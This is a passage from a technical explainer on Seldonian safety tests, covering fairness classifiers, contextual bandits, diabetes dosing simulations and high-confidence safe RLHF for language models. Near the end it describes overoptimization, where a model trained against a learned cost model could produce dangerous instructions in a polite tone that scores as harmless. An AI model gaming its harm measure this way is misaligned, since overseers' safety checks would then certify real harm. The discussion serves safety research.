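| Equal opportunity | false negatives | tolerance of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | false negatives and false positives | tolerance of 0.35 |
| Predictive equality | false positives | tolerance of 0.2 |

The failure rates of the Seldonian version, which used Hoeffding's inequality, and the quasi-Seldonian version stayed below 5% under all five definitions of fairness. The five standard linear classifiers tested for comparison typically returned unfair solutions at every sample size. Two algorithms designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, both often returned unfair classifiers when the training set was small, even under definitions they were designed to enforce.

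The two new algorithms had lower accuracy and solution rates in some cases. With enough data, they consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives. The paper plots accuracy, solution rates and failure rates but doesn't give exact figures.

The comparison is fair as a test of the guarantee but less so as a ranking of algorithms. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints always return a classifier, while an algorithm that can return NSF can avoid failures by doing so. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. For three of the definitions, the researchers had Fairlearn enforce equalized odds as a substitute. They also used Fairlearn's first public release, and Seldonian ML notes that later versions support more of the definitions. The tolerances were also loose enough that a classifier could wrongly reject 10% of capable men and 29% of capable women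 and still satisfy the equal opportunity constraint.

### RobinHood

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) applies the same approach to contextual bandits. These are problems with one decision per person, such as whether to approve a loan, where the data record only the outcome of the action taken. The paper's algorithm, RobinHood, estimates rewards by importance sampling and lets the user supply a definition of fairness. It also doubles the predicted margin during candidate selection.

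The researchers tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, loan approval and criminal recidivism. For the tutoring system, they invented an arithmetic operation, A$B, which multiplies B by A/10 rounded up. For example, 16$4 is 4 × 2, or 8. Participants read a tutorial and answered ten questions. One tutorial explained the operation with code and examples, and another gave a convoluted explanation. A third gave men a straightforward definition and women a wrong one.

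The experiment with all three tutorials used data from 1,403 women and 1,178 men, reweighted to represent a population that was 80% male. With so few women in the population, the third tutorial's harm to them has little effect on the average score. An algorithm that maximizes only that average may still select the tutorial, but a fairness constraint can rule it out.

The loan experiment was less demanding because the policies that earned the most reward already satisfied the constraint, a tolerance of 0.23 on the difference between men's and women's approval rates. In 50 trials, the competing algorithms soon returned fair policies as well. RobinHood also found high-reward fair policies, and its reward approached that of two of the competitors as the training set grew. This result shows that the test can sacrifice little reward when reward and fairness agree, but the experiment didn't measure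 how much is lost when they conflict.

Metevier and colleagues also proved that RobinHood's probability of returning NSF approaches zero as the amount of data grows, provided that an acceptable solution exists. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- At least one solution is inside the tolerance by more than a small fixed margin.
- The reward estimates and the confidence intervals converge to the true values.
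- The constraint function g changes continuously with the rates it combines, so a formula cannot divide by a rate that might be zero.
- The true and estimated scores that guide the search change smoothly from one solution to the next, except at the borders between a countable number of regions.

The first assumption is necessary because more data does not help a solution pass the test if its risk exactly equals the tolerance. With more data, the upper bound gets closer to the tolerance but stays above it on at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets.

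The proof also assumes that the candidate is the true maximum of the search score. RobinHood looks for this maximum with CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples solutions and concentrates on the regions where they score well. If CMA-ES stops at a poor solution, RobinHood can keep returning NSF however much data it has. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that this kind of search makes RobinHood hard to apply to large, high-dimensional datasets. Thomas and colleagues warn that the search could become too slow with very large datasets. The theorem gives no rate, so a user cannot calculate from it how much data would bring the probability of NSF below, say, 10%.

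### Selecting and testing on the same data

Testing a fixed list of l candidates at δ/l each avoids splitting the data, but it makes the bounds wide when the list is long. Cho and colleagues developed safe noisy policy learning (SNPL) for long lists of policies whose effects are small compared with the noise in the data. SNPL uses the whole dataset both to choose a shortlist and to test the shortlisted policies.

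The method relies on algorithmic stability, an idea from research on data privacy. A selection procedure is stable if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any particular shortlist. In SNPL, with n records, such a change can multiply that probability by at most e^(γ/√n), where γ is a small number the user chooses. The shortlist then reveals little about the chance errors in the data, so bounds computed from the same data are almost as reliable as bounds for policies fixed in advance.

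To make up for the remaining dependence, the algorithm replaces δ with a stricter failure probability,

δ′ = (δ − β) · exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/β)/2)),

where β is any number between 0 and δ, chosen to make δ′ as large as possible. With δ at 10% and γ at 0.1, δ′ is about 8.1%. With γ at 0.5, it falls to about 3.5%.

The user names a goal to maximize and one or more guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse by more than a set amount. The algorithm then works as follows:

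1. It sets a pass mark by adding random noise to zero.
2. For each policy in turn, it computes a lower bound on how far each guardrail outcome is above its minimum. It takes the lowest of these bounds and adds fresh noise.
3. If the result is above the pass mark, the policy goes on the shortlist. The algorithm stops when the shortlist is full or the list of policies runs out.
4. It recomputes the bounds for the shortlisted policies, without noise and at the stricter level.
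5. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, it returns the one with the highest estimated value for the goal. If there are none, it keeps the existing policy.

The noise makes the shortlist stable. Without it, one person's record could move a policy across the pass mark. As the dataset grows, each record has less effect, so the algorithm needs less noise.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a large technology company that wanted to raise user retention by choosing which users to send text messages. The guardrails required that retention not fall and that the cost of messages rise by at most 50%. The researchers considered 2,949 candidate policies, allowed up to 10 on the shortlist, and set δ to 10%. They ran 300 simulations, drawing samples of various sizes from about 13,000 records.

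With 12,000 records and bounds valid for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. Splitting the data and testing every policy at a stricter level each did so in at most 34%. SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, SNPL found a new policy about 50% more often than the best alternative. With 4,000 records, testing every policy gave a larger average gain than SNPL, because it could choose from the whole list, while SNPL was limited to a shortlist of ten.

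SNPL never returned an unacceptable policy in these simulations. Data splitting with approximate bounds did much worse on samples of 500 records or fewer. When it used three quarters of the records for the search, up to 44% of the new policies it returned were unacceptable. That share can exceed δ without violating the guarantee, which limits the probability of returning an unacceptable policy across all runs, including those that return no new policy. But this split also leaves at most 125 records for the test, which may be too few for its normal approximation to be accurate.

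Cho and colleagues attribute SNPL's advantage to unstable estimates. When effects are small, a policy that looks acceptable on one part of the data often fails on the other, and an algorithm that splits the data has no second candidate to try. Narrower bounds do not explain the advantage. For a given margin, testing ten shortlisted policies takes about half as much data as testing all 2,949, but testing one candidate on three quarters of the data takes even less.

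The company's experiment produced about 1.2 million records, but most went into building the 2,949 policies. The researchers could not reuse those records to test the policies, so the 13,000 in the simulations came from a very uneven split. SNPL avoids splitting the data a second time, but a user who has no list of policies still needs separate data to build one.

SNPL also did poorly on the researchers' simulated problem with larger effects. These are the results with 2,500 policies:

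| Method | Runs with a new policy | Average gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, a quarter of the data for the search | 51% | 0.051 |
| Testing every policy at a stricter level | 54% | 0.036 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 |

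## Why a high expected reward does not override a failed bound

A Seldonian algorithm uses reward to choose a solution, but not to decide whether that solution passes the safety test. If it tests one candidate, it uses reward beforehand to pick that candidate using D₁. If it tests a fixed list, it uses reward afterwards to choose among the solutions that passed. The test compares an upper bound on risk with the tolerance, and neither number depends on reward.

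The guarantee relies on keeping expected reward out of the safety test. Suppose a clinic added an exception that returned any candidate with an estimated reward above 90. If the search kept producing a candidate with a true risk of 20%, above the tolerance, and a reward far above 90, the algorithm would return it on every dataset, and the failure probability would be 100% instead of at most δ.

### Two policies, one tolerance

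Suppose the clinic has two proposed policies, A and B, and 1,000 independent test cases for each. It sets both τ and δ to 5%. It splits δ evenly between the two policies, so each bound may fail with probability 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of √(ln 40/2,000), or about 4.3 percentage points.

| Policy | Expected reward | Observed harm | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
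| A | 100 | 2% | 6.3% | rejected |
| B | 60 | 0.5% | 4.8% | accepted |

The algorithm returns B, and would do so even if A's reward were a million. If an algorithm tested only one candidate and picked A for its reward, it would return No Solution Found (NSF) without testing B.

A's observed harm is well within the tolerance, so A fails for lack of evidence. At the same observed rate, it would pass with about 2,050 cases. With 10,000, its bound would be about 3.4%, and the algorithm would return A because of its higher reward. A clinic that had chosen the exact binomial bound in advance would have accepted A with the original 1,000 cases, because that bound is about 3.1%. A user who wants A's reward can therefore plan for more data, a tighter bound or a higher tolerance, but only before seeing the test results.

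### Penalties

The usual alternative is a soft constraint, which subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward:

score = reward − λ × harm.

With the observed rates, A scores 100 − 0.02λ and B scores 60 − 0.005λ. A has the higher score unless λ exceeds 40/0.015, or about 2,667. Using the upper bounds instead would not change this threshold, because Hoeffding's inequality adds the same margin to both rates.

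The right λ depends on the scale of the reward. With λ at 3,000, A scores 40 and B scores 45, so B wins. If the clinic records the same rewards in units a tenth the size, they become 1,000 and 600, and A wins by 940 to 585. The safety test gives the same result on both scales. The right λ also depends on how much reward is available, because for any fixed λ, a large enough reward outweighs any amount of harm. If A's reward were 200 on the original scale, B would win only with a λ above about 9,333.

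Thomas and colleagues describe the difficulty a user faces in choosing λ, the weight on harm. If λ is too low, harm has little effect on which solution the algorithm selects, and if it is too high, the primary objective has little effect.

### The penalty in the hiring example

In the résumé example, the penalty added to the squared error is λ times the absolute gap between the groups' mean errors. The researchers tried a range of λ values, averaged the results over 1,000 simulated training sets, and found that a λ of about 4.9 held the average gap to 0.1. An employer could not choose λ this way because it has only one training set.

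The formula they print actually gives a much smaller value. By symmetry, the best line passes through the origin, so it has the form ŷ = θx. Its mean squared error is 2(1 − θ)² + θ², and its gap is 2(1 − θ) when θ is at most 1. Minimizing the error plus λ times the gap gives

θ = (2 + λ)/3 and gap = (2/3)(1 − λ), for λ between 0 and 1.

A gap of 0.1 therefore needs a λ of 0.85, and any λ of 1 or more removes the gap entirely. The published 4.9 probably comes from a different form of penalty. For example, penalizing the square of the gap would require a λ of 4.25. This discrepancy supports the paper's point, since the appropriate λ depends on details that a user has no reason to think about.

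The tolerance is easier to choose than λ because it has a familiar unit. A tolerance of 0.1 means a tenth of a point of aptitude, whereas λ sets how much extra squared error to accept for a given reduction in the gap. Thomas and colleagues call this difference "subtle but important".

Even a λ that works on average does not limit the probability of failure. A line with a large true gap can show almost no gap on a small training set, so the penalty has almost no effect. The researchers ran penalized regression with λ at 2, 4 and 8 on training sets of various sizes, with 200 trials each. The regression always returned a line, and on small training sets that line often had a gap above 0.1.

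Fitting a separate line for each group, another possible remedy, requires knowing each new applicant's group, which a résumé may not reveal. It also fails on small samples. In a second artificial example, with five people per group in each training set, separate lines left an average gap of 0.42 over 1,000 trials.

On the Brazilian students' grades, a λ of 0.1 reduced the gap between men and women only from 0.28 to 0.26 points, while a λ of 1 reduced it to 0.04. When the researchers added the same two penalties to the objective of their quasi-Seldonian algorithm and kept its safety test, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.01. A badly chosen λ in such a combination can make the predictions worse or lead to more NSFs, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

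### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods adjust λ automatically. They work with

L(θ, λ) = reward(θ) − λ(estimated risk(θ) − τ)

and alternate between two steps. The first changes θ to increase L. The second raises λ if the estimated risk is above τ and lowers it, though never below zero, if the estimated risk is below τ. If the process converges, either the estimated risk equals τ or λ is zero. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, works this way.

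This solves the problem of scale. The user sets τ, and if all rewards become ten times larger, so does the λ that the method finds. But the method applies the tolerance to an estimate of risk without accounting for how reliable that estimate is. In the clinic's example, both policies have observed harm below 5%, so λ falls to zero and the method chooses A.

The difference matters most when more reward comes with more risk. A Lagrangian method then tends to choose a solution with an estimated risk of exactly 5%. Even if the estimate is unbiased, the true risk will be above 5% about half the time, and more often if the method used the same data to choose the solution and estimate its risk. The method also has no equivalent of No Solution Found (NSF).

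A Seldonian algorithm can use a Lagrangian search to find a candidate solution and a safety test to determine whether to return it. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a later version of the insulin example, uses an optimizer named after the KKT conditions, the equations that describe where a Lagrangian search should converge.

### The diabetes experiment

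In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues compared penalizing harm in the reward with using a separate safety test. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and inject it before meals. Blood sugar stays high if the dose is too small, which causes damage over the long term, but too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycemia), which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

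The researchers used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. Their main experiment simulated one adult who ate three meals a day, at random times and of random sizes. The dose before each meal was

dose = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (blood sugar − 108) / CF,

where 108 mg/dL is the target blood sugar and CR and CF are settings that a physician has to tune for each patient. A smaller CR means a larger dose for the same meal. For this patient, the best CR was around 10, and a CR of 8.5 caused frequent hypoglycemia.

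The physician's proposed ranges were assumed to be 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The old system drew its daily settings from these ranges, and each of the 27 candidates drew from a region a quarter of the size.

The reward was a penalty averaged over every minute of the day. If g is the blood sugar reading, the penalty was

- (g − 108)²/1,623 for readings below 108
- (g − 108)²/3,246 for readings above 108.

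A reading 50 points too low received a penalty of 1.54, twice the penalty for one 50 points too high. The harm score used only the penalty for low readings. The constraint required a new policy not to increase expected harm, with δ set to 5%.

The baseline algorithm used the same data and reward estimates, but simply returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward. The researchers ran both algorithms 200 times with each amount of data, from five days to a year.

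| Outcome | Baseline | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a new policy | always | sometimes with one month of data, always with about five |
| Increased low blood sugar | often with little data, in at most about 5% of trials from around 75 days | never |
| Reduced expected reward | sometimes | never |

(The supplement equates five months with "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six.)

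The baseline often returned policies that made low blood sugar worse, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high. The main cause was noise in the daily results, which overlapped heavily even between a near-optimal pair of settings and one that caused frequent hypoglycemia. With little data, a candidate often had the highest estimate only by chance. A heavier penalty would not have made the estimates reliable. According to the Seldonian Toolkit, a reward can discourage hypoglycemia without showing the user how likely it is.

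The safety test caused little delay here. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning new policies frequently at around 75 days, about when the baseline became safe in 95% of trials. An algorithm with a much looser bound would have kept returning NSF long after that.

With no violations in 200 trials, the true failure rate at a given amount of data is probably below 1.5%, well within the 5% allowed. This result is partly due to a model of a similar patient, which the researchers used to reduce noise in the estimates. The model was not reliable enough to choose doses, since the settings it rated best would have caused frequent hypoglycemia in the simulated patient being treated. Without the model, the algorithm sometimes increased hypoglycemia, though still in well under 5% of trials.

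The researchers repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator with four definitions of harm, running 32 trials for each combination. The failure rates again stayed well below 5%. Having no failures in 32 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%, so each result is weak evidence by itself, but their consistency across adults and definitions is more convincing.

### When reward favours the harm

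In the main experiment, the baseline became safer with more data because policies with higher reward were mostly also safer. The researchers also tried a constraint that conflicted with the reward. It required that a new policy not increase the time blood sugar spent above 180 mg/dL. For the original patient, they checked that each of the 27 candidates would either violate this constraint or reduce the expected reward.

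The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) in all 32 trials. After a year of data, the baseline was still increasing the time spent with high blood sugar, because accepting this harm gave a higher reward overall. More data helps an algorithm maximize its reward, but cannot correct a reward that favours the harm.

The same conflict appeared in the main experiment, where the constraint covered only low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced hypoglycemia, which started at about 1% of the day, but increased the time spent with high blood sugar. When the researchers started from a worse range of settings, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the algorithm reduced both.

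A candidate can also pass the test without increasing the reward. As printed, the algorithm returns the best candidate that passes and does not check whether it earns more than the current policy. A user who wants to rule out a loss of reward has to add a second constraint for it.

How heavily a reward should penalize each harm is a matter of judgement, and the research group's own choices differ widely. For readings 72 points from the target, the 2019 reward penalizes a low reading twice as much as a high one, while the Seldonian Toolkit's version penalizes it about 35 times as much. Either reward could suit some patients, but an algorithm that relied on reward alone would treat patients very differently depending on which one it used.

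### What a refusal costs

An algorithm that rejects a good policy also does harm, because people lose the policy's benefits. This problem is especially visible in robotics, because a robot has to do something even when no action passes its safety check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives the robot a series of fallbacks: brake safely, back up to a position where acceptable actions existed, search again with more options, and finally ask a human operator to take over. The paper argues that a robot that is safe only because it "stops constantly is not useful", and that researchers should report how often it uses the fallbacks as well as how often it collides. Similarly, researchers would report how often a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) as well as how often it fails.

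A more serious objection is that the fallback itself may be harmful. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a paper on safety filters for controllers, distinguishes a backup policy, which guarantees a return to a safe state, from a fallback policy, which is only another option to check. A filter that relies on a single policy can violate constraints that a different policy would have satisfied.

When a Seldonian algorithm returns NSF, it usually falls back in this weaker sense, because nothing checks the solution that stays in use. In the diabetes experiment, the patient would continue after an NSF with settings drawn from the whole initial range, including CR values close to 8.5.

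Comparing the new policy with the current one partly solves this problem. Suppose the current policy harms 15% of 1,000 patients and a new one harms 5.5% of another 1,000. With a fixed tolerance of 5%, the new policy fails. If the constraint is instead that harm must not increase, the clinic can compute a lower bound for the current policy and an upper bound for the new one, each with a failure probability of 2.5%. The new policy passes because its upper bound, 9.8%, is below the current policy's lower bound, 10.7%. However, this constraint is weak when the current policy is poor, since a policy that harmed 14% of patients would also satisfy it.

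For cases where there is too little data for any solution to pass, Thomas and colleagues mention a weaker standard, under which the algorithm could return a solution unless someone else could use the same data to show with high confidence that it was unacceptable. They reject the option of dropping the constraint and using an ordinary algorithm.

Such a rule would reverse the burden of proof. In the clinic's example, policy A would pass, but so would a policy with observed harm of 9%, because its lower bound would be 4.7%. With very little data, almost any policy would pass. The authors do not think such rules give satisfying guarantees.

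### The sharp edge at the tolerance

With a tolerance of 5%, a policy with a risk of 4.9% is acceptable and one with a risk of 5.1% is not, although the second harms only two more people in every thousand. It seems arbitrary that this small difference matters when a large difference in reward does not.

The probability of passing changes gradually with the true miss rate. With 1,000 tumours and a t-test, a classifier with a true miss rate of 4.9% passes about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 5.1% passes about 4.5% of the time. But the decision on a particular dataset is still abrupt, because this test accepts a classifier with 39 misses and rejects one with 40, whatever their rewards.

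Any rule that must either accept or reject a solution has a similar cutoff. A penalty also has one, at the weight λ where A and B have equal scores. A change in reward moves the penalty's cutoff but not the tolerance. A fixed tolerance is useful when the user wants to tell patients or a regulator in advance how much risk a new policy may carry.

The definition of harm can introduce a second sharp cutoff, which is easier to avoid. One of the researchers' alternative constraints counted the minutes with blood sugar at or below 70 mg/dL, so a reading of 69 counted fully and 71 not at all. The original harm score rose gradually as readings fell further below the target. It also needed less data, probably because many more readings contributed to it.

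Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit may not suit every clinic. They ask whether a slight increase in mild hypoglycemia should be allowed if high blood sugar falls significantly, and how a user would define "slight", "mildly" and "significant". They leave those decisions to practitioners.

### Trading harm against benefit

One objection to giving the constraint priority comes from expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, every outcome has a value, and the best option is the one with the highest average value. If each harm in the clinic's example is as bad as losing 500 units of reward, policy A is worth 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 90 and B is worth 57.5. Even if A's true risk were equal to its upper bound of 6.3%, A would be worth 68.5, so by this standard the safety test rejects the better policy.

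The safety test also differs from expected utility in how it handles uncertainty. When the penalty for harm is proportional to its frequency, expected utility accounts only for the average risk given the evidence. It therefore penalizes a policy known to have a 2% risk and one whose risk is uncertain but averages 2% equally, while a safety test may accept the first and reject the second.

A tolerance would also be odd as a description of someone's complete preferences. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and two policies have passed, one with a 4.5% risk and a reward of 61, the other with a 0.5% risk and a reward of 60. An algorithm that ranks them only by reward chooses the first, accepting 40 more harmed patients per thousand for one more unit of reward. Yet it would reject a policy whose risk was known to be slightly above 5%, whatever the reward. Adding harm to the objective makes the algorithm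 consider differences in risk below the tolerance, but does not remove this absolute limit.

Thomas and colleagues reply that their framework is for problems in which avoiding one harm is strictly more important than any other goal, but no solution can avoid it with certainty. For ordinary trade-offs, they recommend multiobjective methods, which look for solutions where no goal can be improved without making another worse. The user then chooses among those solutions. One application can involve both kinds of problem. In diabetes treatment, they would put low blood sugar in the constraint and use an objective that balances good blood sugar control against the lesser harm of injecting more insulin.

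This reply is persuasive when the user ranks avoiding the harm first, or when the people who bear the risk do not receive the reward. For example, an employer's savings do not compensate applicants whom a biased model underrates. The reply is less persuasive for low blood sugar, where the same patient bears the harm and receives the benefit. The question about slight increases in mild hypoglycemia suggests that even the paper's main example may not involve a strict ranking.

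A user who wants to trade one harm against another can build that tradeoff into the constraint. In one version of the diabetes experiment, the researchers used the reward as the measure of harm, so a new policy could cause more low blood sugar if it reduced high blood sugar enough to compensate. The algorithm changed the policy only when the data showed with about 95% confidence that the expected reward would not fall. Someone maximizing expected utility would switch for any expected gain that outweighed the drawbacks of switching, even if the evidence was much weaker.

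## Safety tests for language models

A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. It is easier to test than a dosing policy in one respect, because a developer can run the candidate on held-out prompts and collect its responses before any user sees them, so the test needs no importance sampling. But harm is harder to measure. A meter can measure a patient's blood sugar, while a person or another model has to judge whether a response is harmful.

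### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators give a single ranking, they have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

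Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so annotators can rank the same pair in opposite orders. Annotators also label a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

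The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmfulness rankings train a cost model C. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, the cost model assumes that

Pr(annotators rank y as more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(x, y) − C(x, y′))).

A response that scores 2 points higher than another should rank as more harmful about 88% of the time. Dai and colleagues also use the safety labels in training, which pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

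The original goal of Safe RLHF was to keep the cost, a learned measure of harmfulness, at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, the method limits the average cost instead and uses a Lagrangian method to balance it against reward. Human evaluators rated the 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. However, the method includes no confidence bound on the average cost.

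### Training with a margin

Chittepu and colleagues added such a bound in High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). During training, the model has to satisfy a stricter constraint than the one it will face in the test:

average cost + K(δ) × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

The factor K(δ) is

K(δ) = ρ₁ · t_B/√B + ρ₂ · t_n/√n,

where B is the number of samples in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t_B and t_n are the Student's t values for samples of those sizes. The researchers set ρ₁ to 4 and ρ₂ to 2 because these values gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in their experiments.

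The term with n is twice the margin of the upcoming safety test, a rule of thumb that Thomas and colleagues also used to choose candidates. The term with B is much larger and allows for the noise in a single batch. The researchers trained on four GPUs with 32 responses on each, held out 4,000 prompts, and set δ to 10%. If B counts all 128 responses, the term with B is about 0.46 and the term with n is about 0.04, so K(δ) is about 0.5.

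The search therefore aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the tolerance, while the test requires a margin of only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. A candidate that reaches the search's target on new prompts is about 32 standard errors below the tolerance, so the test will almost never reject it. The search's larger margin makes No Solution Found (NSF) unlikely but may reduce helpfulness somewhat.

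A Lagrangian search looks for a model that satisfies the stricter constraint. Leaving out terms that do not affect the comparison between responses, it gives each response the score

r − λ[C + K(δ)(C − μ)²/(2s)],

where r is the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the cost. The squared term penalizes unusually harmful responses heavily, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. It also has an odd side effect. With K(δ) at 0.5, once a response's cost is more than two standard deviations below the mean, lowering it further reduces the score, because the response then adds more to the spread than it takes off the average.

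### Other ways to find a candidate

The safety test would work just as well on a candidate found by another search method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model generates text. The candidate is then the model together with the adjusted generation procedure, and the test has to run both.

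Some of these methods have a different kind of guarantee. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) prove that their two algorithms approach the best policy that satisfies an average safety constraint. They also calculate how the required number of training steps and human judgements grows with the desired accuracy. The algorithms use annotators' comparisons of pairs of interactions and their judgements of whether individual interactions are harmful, without fitting a reward model.

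A convergence theorem describes what a search achieves with enough steps and feedback, while a safety test checks the particular model the search produced. The theorem assumes that a known formula links people's judgements to the underlying scores, and that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. A real language model could not store that many numbers, because each state includes the conversation so far. A developer who used a practical approximation of the algorithm would still need to test whether the resulting model was acceptable.

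### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B) and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. Among pairs in which the cost model rated both responses safe, the HC-RLHF response had the higher reward 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. Both methods were trained to raise this reward, so the figures show which was better at raising it but are weaker evidence about which responses people would prefer.

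The researchers therefore also used a separate judge, which they call GPT-4 in the main text but gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model, in the appendix. It compared responses on a set of safety-related prompts and on 100 randomly chosen test prompts. The published percentages imply that there were 83 safety-related prompts.

| Model | Criterion | Prompts | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
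| LLaMA3.2-3B | overall, on safety prompts | 83 | 23 | 46 | 14 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | helpfulness | 100 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | harmlessness | 100 | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | overall, on safety prompts | 83 | 29 | 37 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | helpfulness | 100 | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | harmlessness | 100 | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than about 1% of the time for either model, leaving out ties. The advantage in harmlessness is less certain, because chance alone would produce such splits about 6% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 10% for Qwen2.5-3B. HC-RLHF did better in all six comparisons, but they use only one trained model per method for each base model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

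The clearest gain was in helpfulness, which is surprising because a stricter safety constraint should, if anything, reduce it. The training algorithm may explain this gain. HC-RLHF compares two responses to each prompt and raises the probability of the better one, while Safe RLHF, according to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), uses a more complex algorithm called PPO. If the baseline here also used PPO, some of the difference may be due to the algorithm rather than the margin or the test.

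### Tests that never rejected a model

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with the smallest model. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the original data, with τ at 0 and δ at 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test and was also acceptable on a large separate dataset.

Thirty trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 9.5%, just below the 10% the guarantee allows. The trials also drew on the same original data, so they are less informative than 30 fresh datasets would be.

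Since every candidate passed, the results would have been identical without a safety test. They are evidence that the search produces acceptable models under these conditions, but not much evidence that the test would reject an unacceptable one. A more direct experiment would take a model with an average cost just above τ and test it on many sets of held-out prompts. About 10% of the tests should accept it. This would take much less computation than the original experiment because it would not require training a new model each time.

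The researchers also compared the two methods at stricter tolerances, using LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 examples for the safety test. With τ at 0, −4 and −7, both methods produced acceptable models. At −9 and −12, only HC-RLHF did. Each result comes from a single trial, which they acknowledge is not enough to establish a failure rate.

We would expect this pattern from the two training constraints, since only HC-RLHF aims well below the limit. But it is unclear from the paper whether the researchers retrained Safe RLHF for each tolerance. If they trained it only once, with its usual tolerance of 0, the two failures would show only that its average cost was between −9 and −7.

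The test as printed omits τ, so the results at negative tolerances also cannot be attributed to it. The proof makes the same omission by treating the average cost as equal to g, which is true only when τ is 0. The 30-trial experiment set τ to 0, so the omission doesn't affect it.

### What a cost of zero means

HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point, so the zero point is undetermined. Adding 5 to every score would not change the difference between any two responses' scores, so the cost model would fit the rankings equally well. But a language model with an average cost of −2 would then average 3 and fail at a tolerance of 0 instead of passing.

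The scores could even shift by a different amount for each prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. In practice, the zero point depends on incidental details of how the cost model was set up and trained. Chittepu and colleagues still treat zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful responses when they report that 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe. Dai and colleagues introduced the labels because ordinary preference models do not capture this boundary well.

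The tolerance therefore no longer has a familiar unit, which was its main advantage over a penalty weight. A user cannot tell whether a limit of −4 on the average cost is strict.

Comparing the new model with an existing one would avoid the problem. Suppose the constraint is that the new model's average cost must not exceed the old model's, and both answer the same held-out prompts. The same amount added to every score for a prompt then cancels out when the test subtracts one model's cost from the other's. The user would not need to interpret the zero point, but would have to find the old model's level of harm acceptable.

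### Training against the measure of harm

Even if the cost model's zero is well placed, the guarantee covers the model's scores, which may differ from people's judgements. Liu and colleagues list several ways learned reward and cost models can go wrong, including a poor fit to human preferences and responses unlike those in the training data.

Training can make these errors worse. Chittepu and colleagues describe overoptimization, in which a model's scores on a learned reward keep rising while the quality of its responses falls. The same can happen with cost. If the cost model gives low scores to dangerous instructions written in a polite, cautious tone, training to reduce cost may produce more of that tone without removing the danger.

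Held-out prompts do not reveal this problem, because the test scores the responses with the same cost model that guided the training. If the polite tone lowers the cost on training prompts, it will usually do so on new prompts too. The upper bound can then be valid for the average score while the true harm is far above what the user intended.

One remedy is to have people label the responses to the held-out prompts. If annotators found 20 harmful responses among 4,000, the exact binomial upper bound on the harm rate would be about 0.73% at 95% confidence. This bound would apply to harm as those annotators judge it, even if the cost model made mistakes in training.

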